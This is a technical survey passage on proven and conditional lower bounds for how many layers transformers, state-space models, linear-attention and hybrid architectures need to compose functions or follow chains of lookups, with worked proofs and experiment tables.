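Mod 2L is a complexity class related to NL in which the answer depends on whether the number of successful sequences of guesses is odd. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) relies on a stronger version of the assumption about circuit evaluation, namely that parallel processing cannot speed up circuit evaluation by a polynomial factor.

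Peng and colleagues' theorem does not rule out multiplying long numbers, although they believe it goes a long way towards explaining why language models fail at this and other compositional tasks. They reason that multiplying numbers means evaluating a circuit. Circuit evaluation is hard in general, but multiplication is an easy special case. A program can multiply two numbers one column at a time, as in school, storing only the running total and the carry, which both fit in logarithmic memory. The failures at multiplication therefore need another explanation.

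The argument applies only to circuits with more than about log n levels, because logarithmic memory is enough to evaluate shallower circuits of two-input gates. Peng and colleagues note that the experiments show performance falling rapidly as tasks get deeper. They also call such lower bounds "mere warnings", since they take effect only above some unknown size.

More importantly for chained lookup, the argument does not cover k-fold composition. Each point in a chain has only one outgoing arrow, so a program can follow the chain without guessing. It only needs to store its current position and the number of steps left, which takes logarithmic space, so the problem is in L for every k up to any fixed power of n.

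### Threshold circuits and the ends of two chains

A tighter version of the argument covers long chains. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had already proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and about log n bits of precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. This is the class of problems solvable by circuits with a fixed number of levels and a polynomial number of gates, including threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a given number of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can add n numbers and divide one number by another, which is most of what attention requires.

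TC⁰ lies inside NC¹, which lies inside L. Fixed-depth circuits without threshold gates form the smaller class AC⁰, and they cannot determine whether most of n bits are ones. *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (November 2026) lists the sequence AC⁰, TC⁰, L and P, and describes only the inclusion of AC⁰ in TC⁰ as known to be strict. Replacing L with TC⁰ in Peng and colleagues' theorem makes it stronger, since TC⁰ might differ from NL even if L equals NL.

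In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove a conditional depth bound for a task close to k-fold composition. The prompt contains the arrows of two separate chains of n points each, in any order, followed by a starting point. The model must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no fixed number of layers is enough to solve this task reliably in a single forward pass. For every depth, there are a chain length and a distribution of starting positions for which the error rate is at least some positive constant, whatever the model's parameters are. The theorem doesn't specify the length or the constant, so the guaranteed error could be tiny.

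The proof uses the problem of multiplying a long sequence of permutations of five items, which is complete for NC¹. This resembles following a chain. If there is a column of five points before the first permutation and another after each permutation, each permutation can be drawn as five arrows from one column to the next, and following the arrows from the first column to the last gives the product. Ran-Milo and colleagues reduce this problem to ORD, a question about paths in a directed graph, and then reduce ORD to the task with two chains. A fixed-depth transformer that always found the right end would therefore put a problem complete for NC¹ in TC⁰. ORD is complete for L, so the weaker assumption that TC⁰ and L are different should be enough.

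The result also holds if the model may write a fixed number of intermediate tokens before answering, and if each layer has a position-wise network of polynomial width. It rules out every fixed depth but not a depth that grows very slowly, such as log log n, whereas the cycle conjecture gives the full log k lower bound. However, it does not depend on what MPC machines can do, which differs from what small circuits can do. For example, *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* presents a P-complete problem, yet MPC machines solve the cases that make it P-complete in a constant number of rounds. Ran-Milo and colleagues' model has a causal mask, but their proof does not use it, since threshold circuits can compute masked and unmasked layers equally well.

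## A proved lower bound for several layers with a causal mask

The depth bounds so far depend on conjectures about parallel machines or circuit classes. Chen and colleagues proved one for transformers with a causal mask that needs no conjecture. For every number of layers L, they describe a task of L chained lookups that an L-layer transformer cannot solve on all prompts of n tokens if its size Hdp is at most

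n^(1/16^L).

A transformer with one more layer and one head per layer can solve the same task with a size that grows only like a power of log n. The lower bound holds even if every position has its own attention matrices. L can be any fixed number or grow with n about as slowly as log log n.

### A chain whose links depend on the question

Suppose a prompt begins with a school timetable, in which each token gives the room for one teacher on one weekday. A list of subjects and their teachers follows, and the prompt ends with the tokens "chemistry" and "Tuesday". To find the room for Tuesday's chemistry lesson, a model has to find from the list that Ito teaches chemistry and then look up Ito's room on Tuesday. This is the two-step version of the task that Chen and colleagues call sequential function composition.

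In general, the input consists of a starting value z₀, tables z₁, z₂, …, z_L, and a query w with L − 1 parts, w₁, w₂ and so on. The results are

i₁ = z₁(z₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), i₃ = z₃(w₂, i₂), …

and the model must output i_L. The starting value is a number from 1 to m, and z₁ maps such numbers to one another. The part wₛ is a number from 1 to nₛ. The table zₛ₊₁ has one entry for every pair (wₛ, iₛ), which makes Nₛ = m · n₁ · … · nₛ entries, and each entry is itself a number from 1 to Nₛ. Every table is therefore longer than the one before it in the chain.

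The prompt gives the tables in reverse order, from z_L down to z₁, with one token per entry. Then come one token for z₀ and one for the whole of w, which is also the answer position. (The paper's definition accidentally starts the prompt with the second-to-last table, but the proof includes z_L.)

Three layers are enough to answer the timetable question. At the token "Tuesday", the first layer fetches "chemistry", the second fetches "Ito" and the third fetches the room. For L steps, the last token fetches z₀ in the first layer and one more result in each later layer, so this method needs L + 1 layers.

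Doubling solves k-hop induction in about log k layers, but here the mask prevents it. Doubling requires each position to have a single successor, determined by earlier tokens alone. Here, an entry of zₛ with the value i has nₛ possible successors in zₛ₊₁, one for each value of wₛ. The token that links chemistry to Ito can attend to the timetable, but the day comes later in the prompt, so the mask prevents that token from using it to select one of Ito's rooms. Without w, the tables would form a chain in which every link points backwards, and doubling would work. The two results don't conflict because they are about different tasks.

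With only five weekdays, a two-layer model can get around the mask. In the first layer, the chemistry entry fetches all five of Ito's rooms while the last token fetches "chemistry". In the second layer, the last token reads the five rooms from the chemistry entry and picks Tuesday's. This works whenever the model is large enough to carry n₁ table entries at once, so for the lower bound to hold, the query needs more possible values than the model can carry. With the table sizes that Chen and colleagues choose for L = 2, n₁ is about n^(2/7). Two layers of slightly more than that size can therefore solve the task, while the theorem excludes only sizes up to n^(1/256), so the true threshold is somewhere between the two.

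### Players who forget the questions

To prove the bound, Chen and colleagues turn the transformer into a game for L + 2 players, lined up in the order of the prompt. Player L, who holds z_L, is at the front, followed by players L − 1, …, 1 and 0, and then by the player who holds w, here called player W. The game has one round, or epoch, per layer.

In each epoch, every player questions all the players earlier in the input. Questions have no length limit, so the asker sends everything they know. Each answer may have at most 2Hdp bits for each token the asker holds. Player W holds one token and gets up to 2Hdp bits from each of the others, while a player with a table of a million entries can get a million times as much. All players then add the answers they received to what they know, but forget the questions. After L epochs, player W must name i_L.

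Players forget the questions they are asked because, under a causal mask, the vector at a position never depends on later tokens. A question from a later player must therefore not change what an earlier player knows. Without this rule, player W could tell all the other players the value of w in the first epoch, and they could then start composing their tables.

The reduction to this game regroups the softmax as the one-layer proof does. Suppose each player knows the transformer's vectors at their own positions after some layer. Player i sends these vectors to player j, who computes the next layer's queries from them. For each of player i's positions, player j sends back the same kind of partial sums that Faye sent, which take at most 2Hdp bits. Player i combines the answers into the vectors after the next layer. An L-layer transformer that solves the task would therefore let the players win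 in L epochs.

The rule about answer lengths explains why the tables must differ so much in size. If z₁ were as long as z₂, player 1 could receive all of z₂ in the first epoch, provided that 2Hdp is at least the number of bits in one entry. Each table therefore has to be far longer than the next one in the prompt. But this gives the players at the front most of the information, so the players at the back need to hold z₀ and w, which the others lack.

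### The proof for two layers

For L = 2 there are four players and two epochs. Chen and colleagues express all sizes as powers of K, which for two layers is (16Hdp)⁸:

| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
| Entries in z₂ | K¹⁴ |
| Entries in z₁ | K¹⁰ |
| Possible values of w | K⁴ |
| Values of z₀ used in the proof | K⁸ |
| Different tables z₁ used in the proof | K |

In the proof, we suppose that the players always win and look for a large set of tables z₂ that player W cannot tell apart, even though they require different answers.

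The first step restricts z₁. In the first epoch, player W knows only w, so player 1's reply depends only on w and z₁. The list of replies for all K⁴ values of w has 2Hdp · K⁴ bits. By the pigeonhole principle, at least a 2^(−2Hdp·K⁴) fraction of all tables z₁ produce the same list. From these, Chen and colleagues select K tables that, together with K⁸ values of z₀, produce at least K⁹/64 different results i₁. Such a selection must exist, because otherwise all the remaining tables would map the K⁸ starting values to a small set of results, and far too few tables do that.

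The second step fixes everything that player 2 says, and the question is how many bits that takes:

| Player 2's answers | What they depend on, besides z₂ | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| To W, first epoch | w | 2Hdp · K⁴ |
| To W, second epoch | w and z₀ | 2Hdp · K¹² |
| To player 0, both epochs | z₀ and z₁ | 4Hdp · K⁹ |
| To player 1, both epochs | z₁ | 4Hdp · K¹¹ |

The proof depends on the second row. Player W asks its second question after player 1 has answered, so the question could otherwise depend on z₁. Because the first step kept only tables z₁ for which player 1's answer is the same, player W's second question and player 2's reply contain no information about z₁ beyond what all K tables have in common.

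The answers have at most 16Hdp · K¹² = K^12.125 bits in total, since 16Hdp = K^(1/8). By the pigeonhole principle, there is a set R containing at least a 2^(−K^12.125) fraction of all tables z₂ for which player 2 gives the same answers. Players 0 and 1 learn about z₂ only from player 2, so everything player W receives is the same for every table in R.

If player W is always right, all tables in R must agree on the entry for every pair (w, i₁). There are K⁴ values of w and at least K⁹/64 values of i₁, so the tables agree on at least K¹³/64 entries. Each entry has K¹⁴ possible values, so tables that agree on this many entries make up at most a 2^(−(K¹³/64)·log K¹⁴) fraction of all tables. R contains a much larger fraction, so player W must be wrong on some input.

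If the second question could depend on z₁, player 2's replies to it would have 2Hdp · K¹³ bits. For all but the smallest models, this is more than the K¹³/64 entries contain, so the proof would no longer reach a contradiction. Player W can learn i₁ from player 0 during the second epoch, but there is no third epoch in which to ask player 2 about it.

### More layers, by induction

For larger L, Chen and colleagues repeat this argument one player at a time. At stage s, they divide the players into a back group (W, 0, 1, …, s − 1) and a front group (s, …, L). They look for what they call an indistinguishable decomposition, which consists of a set Z of inputs for the back group and a set R of inputs for the front group. For any input in Z, the back group must get the same answers from the front group in the first s epochs, whichever input in R the front group has. Z must allow every value of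 w. Each other player in the back group has its own list of permitted inputs, and inputs from different lists can be combined freely.

R and Z must meet two size conditions at every stage. R must contain a large enough fraction of the front group's possible inputs to leave much about the front tables undetermined. The inputs in Z must produce many different results iₛ₋₁, so that many entries of the next table matter. The two-layer proof above constructs such a pair for s = 2.

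Going from stage s to stage s + 1 moves player s from the front group to the back group. The proof first selects a limited number of tables zₛ and a set of inputs for players s + 1 to L such that every combination of the two lies in R. It picks the tables one at a time, requiring each to add enough new results iₛ, and after each choice keeps only the inputs for the other front players that are compatible with all the tables chosen so far.

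It then fixes the answers from the new front group over s + 1 epochs. Stage s has already fixed the answers to players W to s − 1 for the first s epochs. In epoch s + 1, the questions these players ask don't depend on which of the selected tables player s holds, because all of those tables came from R and player s has therefore given the same answers for each. The players in front of player s never learn anything about zₛ, because they forget questions. One set of answers therefore works for all the selected tables. This is the same saving as in the second row of the table, and without it the answers would take too many bits at every stage.

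Finally, the proof fixes the answers to player s in all s + 1 epochs. These answers are long because player s holds a long table, but the proof has kept few versions of that table. The pigeonhole principle again leaves a large set of inputs for players s + 1 to L. This set becomes the new R.

At stage L, only player L is left in the front group. Player W has heard the same answers for every table in R, and the contradiction is the same as for two layers.

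Each stage of the argument selects compatible tables, which reduces R drastically. As a result, the number of versions of each player's input that the proof can keep is only about the eighth root of the number for the previous player. To have enough left for the last stage, the proof has to start with tables whose sizes are very large powers of the model's size, so the exponent in the theorem shrinks quickly as L grows.

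### Prompts of 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens

With L = 2 the exponent is 1/256. At a million tokens, the theorem then excludes models up to a size of about 1.06, which at best means one head that passes on a single one-bit number. For larger thresholds, the prompts have to be absurdly long:

| Layers | Exponent | Threshold at a million tokens | Tokens needed for a threshold of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 2.4 | 10⁴⁸ |
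| 2 | 1/256 | 1.06 | 10⁷⁶⁸ |
| 3 | 1/4,096 | 1.003 | 10^12,288 |
| 4 | 1/65,536 | 1.0002 | 10^196,608 |

Identifying one position among 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens takes about 2,550 bits, so a model of size 1,000 could not pass on even one position number. For a model with 96 layers, the threshold reaches 2 only when n has about 10¹¹⁵ digits.

With the table sizes from the proof, a two-layer prompt has roughly (16Hdp)¹¹² tokens. For Hdp = 1,000 that is about 10⁴⁷¹, less than the 10⁷⁶⁸ given by the simple formula. Even for Hdp = 1 it is about 10¹³⁵, so the proof does not apply to a prompt of a million tokens.

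The one-layer row shows how loose the general theorem can be. For L = 1, w has no parts, and the task is to look up z₁(z₀) at a token that does not hold z₀. This is the same problem as the question about Einstein's birthplace, for which Faye's message must have n log n bits. At a million tokens, the direct argument requires about 20 million bits, while the general theorem requires only 2.4. The multi-layer bound could be just as loose, and the gap between n^(1/256) and n^(2/7) for two layers leaves much room for improvement.

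The theorem also doesn't bound how often a model is wrong. Chen and colleagues prove that every deterministic strategy fails on at least one input, whereas Peng and colleagues derive an error rate over random tables for one layer.

Chen and colleagues write that their result gives a theoretical justification for experiments in which transformers fail at multi-digit multiplication and logic puzzles as the number of steps grows. However, at the lengths of those problems, the result doesn't rule out any model that anyone would train. It does prove that one extra layer can replace a very large increase in size, and it is the first proof of such a trade-off for transformers with two or more layers that doesn't rely on a conjecture. Chen and colleagues also note that a single small layer is enough for the task with chain of thought.

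### Removing the mask

Without the mask, Chen and colleagues solve the same task in at most 2 log₂ L + 1 layers. In the first layer, every position attends to the last token and copies w. Each table entry's position can then determine which entry comes next, and the model can double the length of its jumps, as in k-hop induction. For 16 steps this takes nine layers, compared with 17 for the masked construction, but for two or four steps the formula gives no saving. Moving w to the front of the prompt would have much the same effect under a mask, since every token could then attend to it.

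Small unmasked transformers therefore need far fewer layers than small masked ones on this task. An earlier separation between the two, by Ethan Ewer and others, relied on a conjecture about how hard it is to count triplets.

A lower bound for unmasked transformers would be much harder to prove. Michael Hahn suggested in a 2020 footnote that it would require new results about circuits, and Chen and colleagues worked out the argument. Their argument concerns circuits made of symmetric gates. A symmetric gate, such as AND, OR, majority or parity, can have any number of inputs, and its output depends only on how many of them are 1. A circuit's size, S, is its number of wires, counted as the total number of inputs to all its gates.

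Chen and colleagues show that an unmasked transformer with 6L layers and a size of about (S/n)² can imitate any symmetric circuit with L levels and S wires. The transformer has 5S/n heads per layer, and each head fetches one input of a gate. If a gate has more inputs than a layer has heads, several positions each count some of them. Another head averages these partial counts, and the position-wise function multiplies the average by the number of positions to recover the total. The remaining layers look up the gate's output for that total. The n positions are just enough to hold all the gates of one level.

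A proof that unmasked transformers with 18 layers need a size of at least n^ε for some task would imply that symmetric circuits with three levels need about n^(1+ε/2) wires for it. When Chen and colleagues wrote their paper, no one knew a non-trivial lower bound even for three-level symmetric circuits with a number of wires proportional to n. Kozachinskiy likewise gives this simulation as the reason bounds for softmax transformers with a fixed number of layers are so hard to prove.

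Known lower bounds for threshold circuits don't help either. The best lower bounds on their number of wires are only slightly more than linear in n, but a threshold circuit needs at least about n² wires to simulate one attention layer.

The simulation uses different parameters at different positions, which leaves a loophole. If all positions must share their parameters, a small transformer has too few to store much about any particular input length. A lower bound then follows immediately from the standard theorem that programs can solve more problems when given more running time. Chen and colleagues consider this bound uninteresting because it does not depend on how attention works. Their own proof does not require shared parameters.

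The mask blocks the simulation because a position cannot read gate values from later positions. But the simulation would work if the prompt ended with enough blank tokens, because each level of the circuit could then use its own block of positions, located after the previous level's block. The lower bound therefore relies on the prompt having almost no tokens after the tables.

### Repeating the question makes the task easy

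This matters for an attempt to extend the theorem. In *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026) looked for a function that quantum circuits with very few levels can compute but small masked transformers of fixed depth cannot. They started from Chen and colleagues' task, which they call the iterated index function. Quantum circuits need extra operations to copy their input, so the new version supplies t copies of every table, of z₀ and of w. The correct output is the usual answer if all the copies agree, and 0 otherwise.

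Here t is the number of possible histories, where a history is a guess at z₀, w and all the intermediate results before the last lookup. For L = 2, t = K²⁴. The quantum circuit checks all histories in parallel, each on its own copy of the input. It needs a number of levels proportional to log log n, followed by a single AND gate.

Arunachalam and colleagues' proof does not establish their claim that the lower bound for transformers carries over to this version with a somewhat smaller exponent. In the communication game, each player now holds t times as many tokens and may receive answers t times as long. For L = 2, the limit on an answer's length is at least K²⁴ bits, whereas the longest table has only about 14K¹⁴ log K bits. Player 2 can therefore send the whole table to player W in the first epoch, so Chen and colleagues' bound no longer applies. The proof ends with the inequality that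 the model's size is at least a small power of n. But n is defined, up to a constant, as a fixed power of the model's size, so the inequality is true whether or not the model solves the task.

A small two-layer transformer can solve the repeated task for every fixed L using the quantum circuit's method. The prompt ends with t copies of w, and each of these positions can handle one history. In the first layer, L + 1 heads at that position look up z₀ and the L table entries that the history specifies. All the addresses are known in advance, so the lookups can run in parallel. If the results match the history, the position-wise function marks the position and stores the answer. In the second layer, the last token attends to the marked position and reads the answer from it. An extra head in the first layer compares each token with the same token in the previous copy, and another in the second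 layer checks for any mismatch.

The iterated index function itself is still hard for L layers, but this repeated version can't separate quantum circuits from transformers. The example also shows that the lower bound can fail when the prompt includes extra tokens, even if they contain no new information. These tokens provide more positions after the tables, where the model can try every possible value of i₁ without needing an earlier layer to find the right one. Arunachalam and colleagues exclude chain of thought from their bound, but here the extra tokens are already in the prompt and the model doesn't write any of them.

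### Other extensions

The method has also led to results for other architectures. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) applies indistinguishable decompositions to models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less computation. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) considers state-space models, which read the prompt from left to right and keep a memory of fixed size. An L-layer model of this kind that composes L + 3 tables of N entries with an error rate of at most one in three must have d²p at least proportional to N/L³. Unlike the transformer bound, this bound is linear in the table size and allows for errors.

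For softmax transformers, the lower bound also still depends on limited precision. The VC-dimension argument removes this condition for one layer, but according to Kozachinskiy and colleagues, nobody has proved a lower bound for several softmax layers with unlimited precision, even with a causal mask.

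## How changing the attention mechanism changes the limits

Softmax attention compares every token with every earlier one. For a million tokens, that means about 500 billion scores per head in each layer, and a model that generates text must also keep a key and a value for every token it has read. To reduce this computation and memory, engineers have built mechanisms that either keep a fixed-size summary or compare only some pairs of tokens. Most of these cannot use doubling, so they need about as many layers as there are links. Theorists have also designed richer mechanisms that compose functions within a single layer.

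### What a fixed-size state can pass on

A recurrent layer processes the tokens in order and keeps a list of numbers called its state. At each token it computes a new state from the old state and the token, so the amount of computation per token stays the same however long the prompt is. State-space models such as Mamba use recurrent layers in which the new state is a linear function of the old one plus a term computed from the token.

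Linear attention, also called kernel attention, is recurrent too. It replaces exp(q · k) with φ(q) · φ(k), where φ turns a vector into m positive numbers. The output at position i is then

yᵢ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀSᵢ / φ(qᵢ)ᵀzᵢ, where Sᵢ = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ and zᵢ = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ).

Neither sum depends on the query, so the layer can update both with each new token. Together they form a state of m(d + 1) numbers. Softmax attention cannot be computed this way, because no φ with finitely many outputs reproduces the exponential exactly.

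Doubling can require far more information than a recurrent state can hold. In each step, every position in the second half of the prompt may have to read a pointer from a different position in the first half. With a million tokens, that is 500,000 pointers of 20 bits each, or 10 million bits. Softmax attention can deliver them because each position has its own query and receives its own Hdp bits. A recurrent layer with a state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can pass only 65,536 bits from the first half to the second, and all the later positions share them.

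Sanford and colleagues proved lower bounds for k-hop induction using a multi-player version of pointer chasing, in which each player holds one block of the string and each layer corresponds to a round of messages. A recurrent model needs either at least k layers or a state whose size in bits is at least proportional to n/k⁶. The same holds for linear attention, with Hmdp as the number of bits. Unlike the log k lower bound for softmax transformers, these bounds don't depend on a conjecture.

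For a fixed number of hops k, the required state therefore grows in proportion to the input length n. But k⁶ grows so quickly that the bound is weak for long chains. At a million tokens, n/k⁶ is only 1 when k is 10.

Sparse windows have a similar limit. In the Longformer, a token attends to the tokens within a distance w and to every g-th token of the prompt, so few tokens in one block are visible from the next. Sanford and colleagues proved that a small model of this kind again needs k layers unless the window, or the number of globally visible tokens, grows almost linearly with n. At that point the mechanism no longer saves much computation compared with full attention.

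Some newer models compress each block of B tokens into one vector and choose the blocks with the highest scores. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* analyzes this design on a different kind of lookup, where each position holds a number and the model must determine whether that number and some earlier one sum to a multiple of M. One layer of full attention can do this with one head, dimension 3 and log n bits of precision. One layer of the block mechanism needs a size proportional to B log n, which is as many bits as a block contains.

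### Composition with a linear update

In k-hop induction, the hops go backwards through the prompt, but a recurrent state is updated from left to right. If the prompt instead gives a starting value and then the tables f₁, f₂ and so on in the order of use, a program can read it once and remember only the current result and a few counters, which takes about log N bits for tables of N entries. A single recurrent layer with an unrestricted update rule can do the same.

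State-space models still need many layers, because a linear update cannot compare the stored result with the index of the current entry. The earlier theorem from *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* shows that an L-layer model that composes L + 3 functions must have d²p at least proportional to N/L³, where d is the state dimension.

In the proof, each token changes the state h into Ah + b, where A and b do not depend on h. The tokens of a whole table therefore combine into one map of the same form, described by d² + d numbers. The player who holds the table can send this map without knowing the incoming state, so all players can send their messages at once, and each layer takes one round of communication.

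Alice now holds the odd-numbered tables, and Bob holds the even-numbered ones. Alice sends her first-round messages. Bob can then work out his second-round messages, so he sends his first- and second-round messages together. Alice replies with her second- and third-round messages, and they continue in this way. L rounds therefore take only L + 1 alternating messages, which are too few to follow L + 3 links unless the messages are long.

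With L + 4 layers, a state of one number is enough. The first layer stores the starting value. As the model reads the table fᵢ, layer i outputs the entry that its stored value points to and zero for every other entry. Layer i + 1 adds up these outputs, so it holds the next result by the end of the table.

The theorem barely constrains models of ordinary dimensions. With 24 layers and tables of a million entries, N/L³ is about 72, while d²p is already 4,096 for a state of only 16 numbers with 16 bits each.

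The paper also considers models that write intermediate tokens. If these come after the whole prompt, the bound does not change, because the last player can generate them from the final states without any more messages. But if the model can insert one token of its own after each input token, a single layer with about log N bits of state can compose any number of functions. The inserted token feeds the state back as input, so the next update can depend on the state in any way, not just linearly. The model would have to pause after every token of the prompt, and the construction uses tokens that are vectors of numbers instead of words.

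For linear updates, what a layer can do depends on how the state's bits are grouped into numbers, as well as on how many bits there are. A state of two one-bit numbers allows 64 maps of the form Ah + b, while a state of one two-bit number allows only 16. The paper proves that neither kind of state can always replace the other.

### An index after the bits

A softmax layer of constant size can return bit i of a string when the index i is the final token. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that small recurrent models, state-space models and linear-attention models with a causal mask cannot do this with any fixed number of layers. The obstacle is memory, because these models must process the whole string before the index shows which bit is needed.

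The definition of causal complexity uses a fingerprint for each position, which is a short list of numbers that summarises all earlier inputs to the layer. The layer's output at that position must be computable from the fingerprint and the current token. The causal complexity is the smallest possible total of the fingerprint's length and the number of arithmetic steps needed to finish the computation (or the layer's dimension, if that is larger). The fingerprint is the state in recurrent and state-space layers, and the two sums S and z in linear attention. A softmax layer has no short fingerprint in general.

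Under a causal mask, the vectors at the positions of the bits don't depend on the index, in any layer. The string therefore affects the final token only through one fingerprint per layer, and these L fingerprints must determine every bit. The VC-dimension argument from the one-layer proofs then applies, with the fingerprints as parameters and the index as input, and rules out small models at any precision. This argument gave the first lower bounds for several layers with unlimited precision, though not for softmax layers.

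The table gives the number of layers that small models need, in the sense of size used by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, which counts parameters instead of bits:

| Mechanism | Index before the bits | Index after the bits |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 2 | 1 |
| Linear attention without a mask | 2 | 2 |
| Linear attention with a causal mask | 2 | no fixed number |
| State-space model | 2 | no fixed number |
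| Recurrent network | 1 | no fixed number |

Without a mask, two linear-attention layers can use the marker construction described earlier wherever the index appears in the input. If the index comes first, a recurrent network stores it and saves the right bit when that bit arrives. A state-space model needs a second layer for the comparison.

When trained with the index last, three models that the theory predicts will fail (masked linear attention, Mamba and a GRU, which is a recurrent network) all reached perfect accuracy on eight-bit strings. On 64 bits, none of them did in any of five runs, with up to four layers. Like the one-layer softmax models in the same experiments, they had room for far more than 64 bits, so the fingerprint argument does not explain failures at this length, although the order in which the mechanisms fail is consistent with it.

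### A few full layers among many cheap ones

Many recent language models, including Kimi K3, Gemma 3 and OLMo Hybrid, combine a few full attention layers with a larger number of cheap ones. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* asks whether the cheap layers can make up for missing full ones on Chen and colleagues' task of L chained lookups. L + 1 full layers solve it with a small size. A model with L − 1 full layers, each followed by 2^(3L²) linear-attention layers, cannot solve it if

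Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L+2)).

For L = 2, this means one full layer and 4,096 linear ones. The proof adds messages to the communication game from the previous section. For each linear layer, every player passes the next player one message, whose length does not depend on how many tokens the receiver holds. These messages add little to the much longer ones that full attention allows. The exponent is again tiny (1/1,024 for L = 2), so at a million tokens the theorem excludes models only up to a size of about 1.01.

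In *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*, Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026) prove a much larger bound for a single block with one full attention layer and any number of recurrent layers. The prompt lists a table for f, then a table for g, then x, and the model must output f(g(x)). The proof uses a game with three players, each of whom sees all but one of f, g and x. The player who doesn't know x sends the recurrent states at the ends of the two tables. The player who doesn't know g sends the part of the softmax sums that comes from f. The player who doesn't know f finishes the computation. By an older theorem, this game requires on the order of √n bits, so the product of the width, the precision and the number of layers must be at least of that order.

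The formula counts only the recurrent layers after the attention layer, but it must also count those before it. Otherwise, 2n narrow recurrent layers at the start could each store one table entry and together do both lookups without attention. Even with all layers counted, the √n bound is weak. A block of width 4,096 with 16-bit numbers and three recurrent layers has a capacity of 262,144 bits, so the tables would need about 69 billion entries before the bound could apply, ignoring the unspecified constant.

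Some hybrids let the later layers read the few highest-scoring keys and values stored by the full attention layer. Eitan and colleagues prove that reading a fixed number of them doesn't avoid the √n bound, and propose multi-hop retrieval attention (MuRA) instead. MuRA retrieves the positions a token attends to most strongly, then the positions those attend to most strongly, and so on for m hops. In a prompt about Chopin, the question "Frédéric" leads to the entry "Frédéric's father is Nicolas", which leads to "Nicolas was born in 1771".

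One such block with m hops can compose m functions by retrieving one position per hop, using one head, a width proportional to m and about log n bits of precision. A block with m hops and a fixed number of layers needs a capacity on the order of n^(1/(m+1)) to compose m + 1 functions. The block still follows the links one after another, but it does so in a list of stored positions instead of using more layers.

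They trained small blocks on tables of 25 to 30 entries. Each block had one full attention layer and four cheap layers, and the MuRA versions retrieved about 32 positions in total. Average accuracy over three runs was as follows, where guessing would give about 4 per cent:

| Cheap layers | 1 function | 2 functions | 3 functions | 4 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRA, one hop | 83% | 44% | 6% | 4% |
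| MuRA, two hops | 100% | 99% | 30% | 4% |
| MuRA, three hops | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| MuRA, four hops | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear attention | 100% | 58% | 15% | 9% |
| Window of 32 tokens | 100% | 85% | 60% | 4% |
| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | 82% | 26% | 14% | 8% |

The steps in the MuRA rows match the theorem, but the theorem implies such steps only for tables much longer than 30 entries. The steps here reflect what the blocks learned under one training procedure, which also gave the blocks the correct answers to all the shorter chains.

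### Hashing preserves doubling

An attention mechanism can save time without compressing the prompt into a small state. In a doubling step, each position needs only one match, so the mechanism doesn't have to score all the other tokens if it can find that match directly. *Fast attention mechanisms* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes approximate nearest-neighbour attention, which averages only the values whose keys lie close to the query.

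The mechanism uses locality-sensitive hashing to find keys close to a query. A hash function assigns each vector a code, and nearby vectors are more likely to share a code than distant ones. For each code, the layer stores the sum of the values whose keys have that code and the number of those keys. It then hashes the query, reads the sum stored for the resulting code and divides by the count. Using several tables with different hash functions reduces the chance of missing a close key.

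The running time grows roughly as n^(1 + 3/c²), where the mechanism must include keys within a certain distance of the query and may include keys up to c times that distance. With c = 10, the exponent is 1.03. Memory still grows with prompt length, so different positions can retrieve different pointers.

Liu and colleagues proved that a model with hashing-based attention solves k-hop induction with a number of layers proportional to log k. Its width has to grow as a fixed power of n, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, whereas the softmax construction needs only constant width. They also proved that hashing-based models can simulate any linear-attention model with at most a constant factor more layers, so hashing is at least as powerful as linear attention for these tasks. The conditional log k lower bound also applies to hashing.

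The experiments cover only single lookups, not longer chains. Hashing has no useful gradient, so the researchers trained models with softmax attention and then replaced it with hashing. On one-hop induction with 100 tokens, the converted two-layer model's error fell to about 0.1 when it used enough hash tables.

### Scoring three tokens at once

An ordinary attention score involves two tokens. To find f(g(x)), a layer has to match three: the question x, the entry of g for x, and the entry of f for g(x). Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention*, therefore give a weight to every pair of tokens j and k as seen from position i. Each token has three vectors, a, b and c, and the weight is proportional to

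exp(aᵢ · bⱼ + bⱼ · cₖ + cₖ · aᵢ).

The output is the weighted average of the products of two values, one from j and one from k, multiplied coordinate by coordinate.

For composition, they choose the vectors so that the exponent for entry j of g and entry k of f is

−n²[(x − j)² + (g(j) − k)²],

up to a constant factor. This is zero if j = x and k = g(x), and at most −n² for every other pair. Almost all the weight therefore goes to the correct pair, and the product of its values contains f(g(x)). One head of constant dimension is enough.

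The argument about Faye, Grace and Xavier no longer applies, because the weight of an entry of f now depends on the entry of g paired with it, so Faye can't compute her share of the sum without Grace's table.

Going through all the triples takes time proportional to n³. Strassen attention is faster because the exponent in each triple's weight is a sum of pairwise products, so the total weight at position i is the i-th diagonal entry of a product of three n-by-n matrices. Similar products give the numerator. Fast matrix multiplication, which Volker Strassen discovered, takes time n^ω, with ω below 2.372. At a million tokens, this would take about 170 times as many steps as n². The algorithm that achieves this bound is impractical, and real programs take time n^2.81 or n³.

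In experiments on four tasks, only Strassen attention and third-order attention, an older mechanism that also scores triples, reached high accuracy on all four. One task was a simplified form of function composition, in which a single table was applied twice and the model had to tell whether the result was 1. On this task, Strassen attention was slightly more accurate than third-order attention and took about as long per training epoch as ordinary attention.

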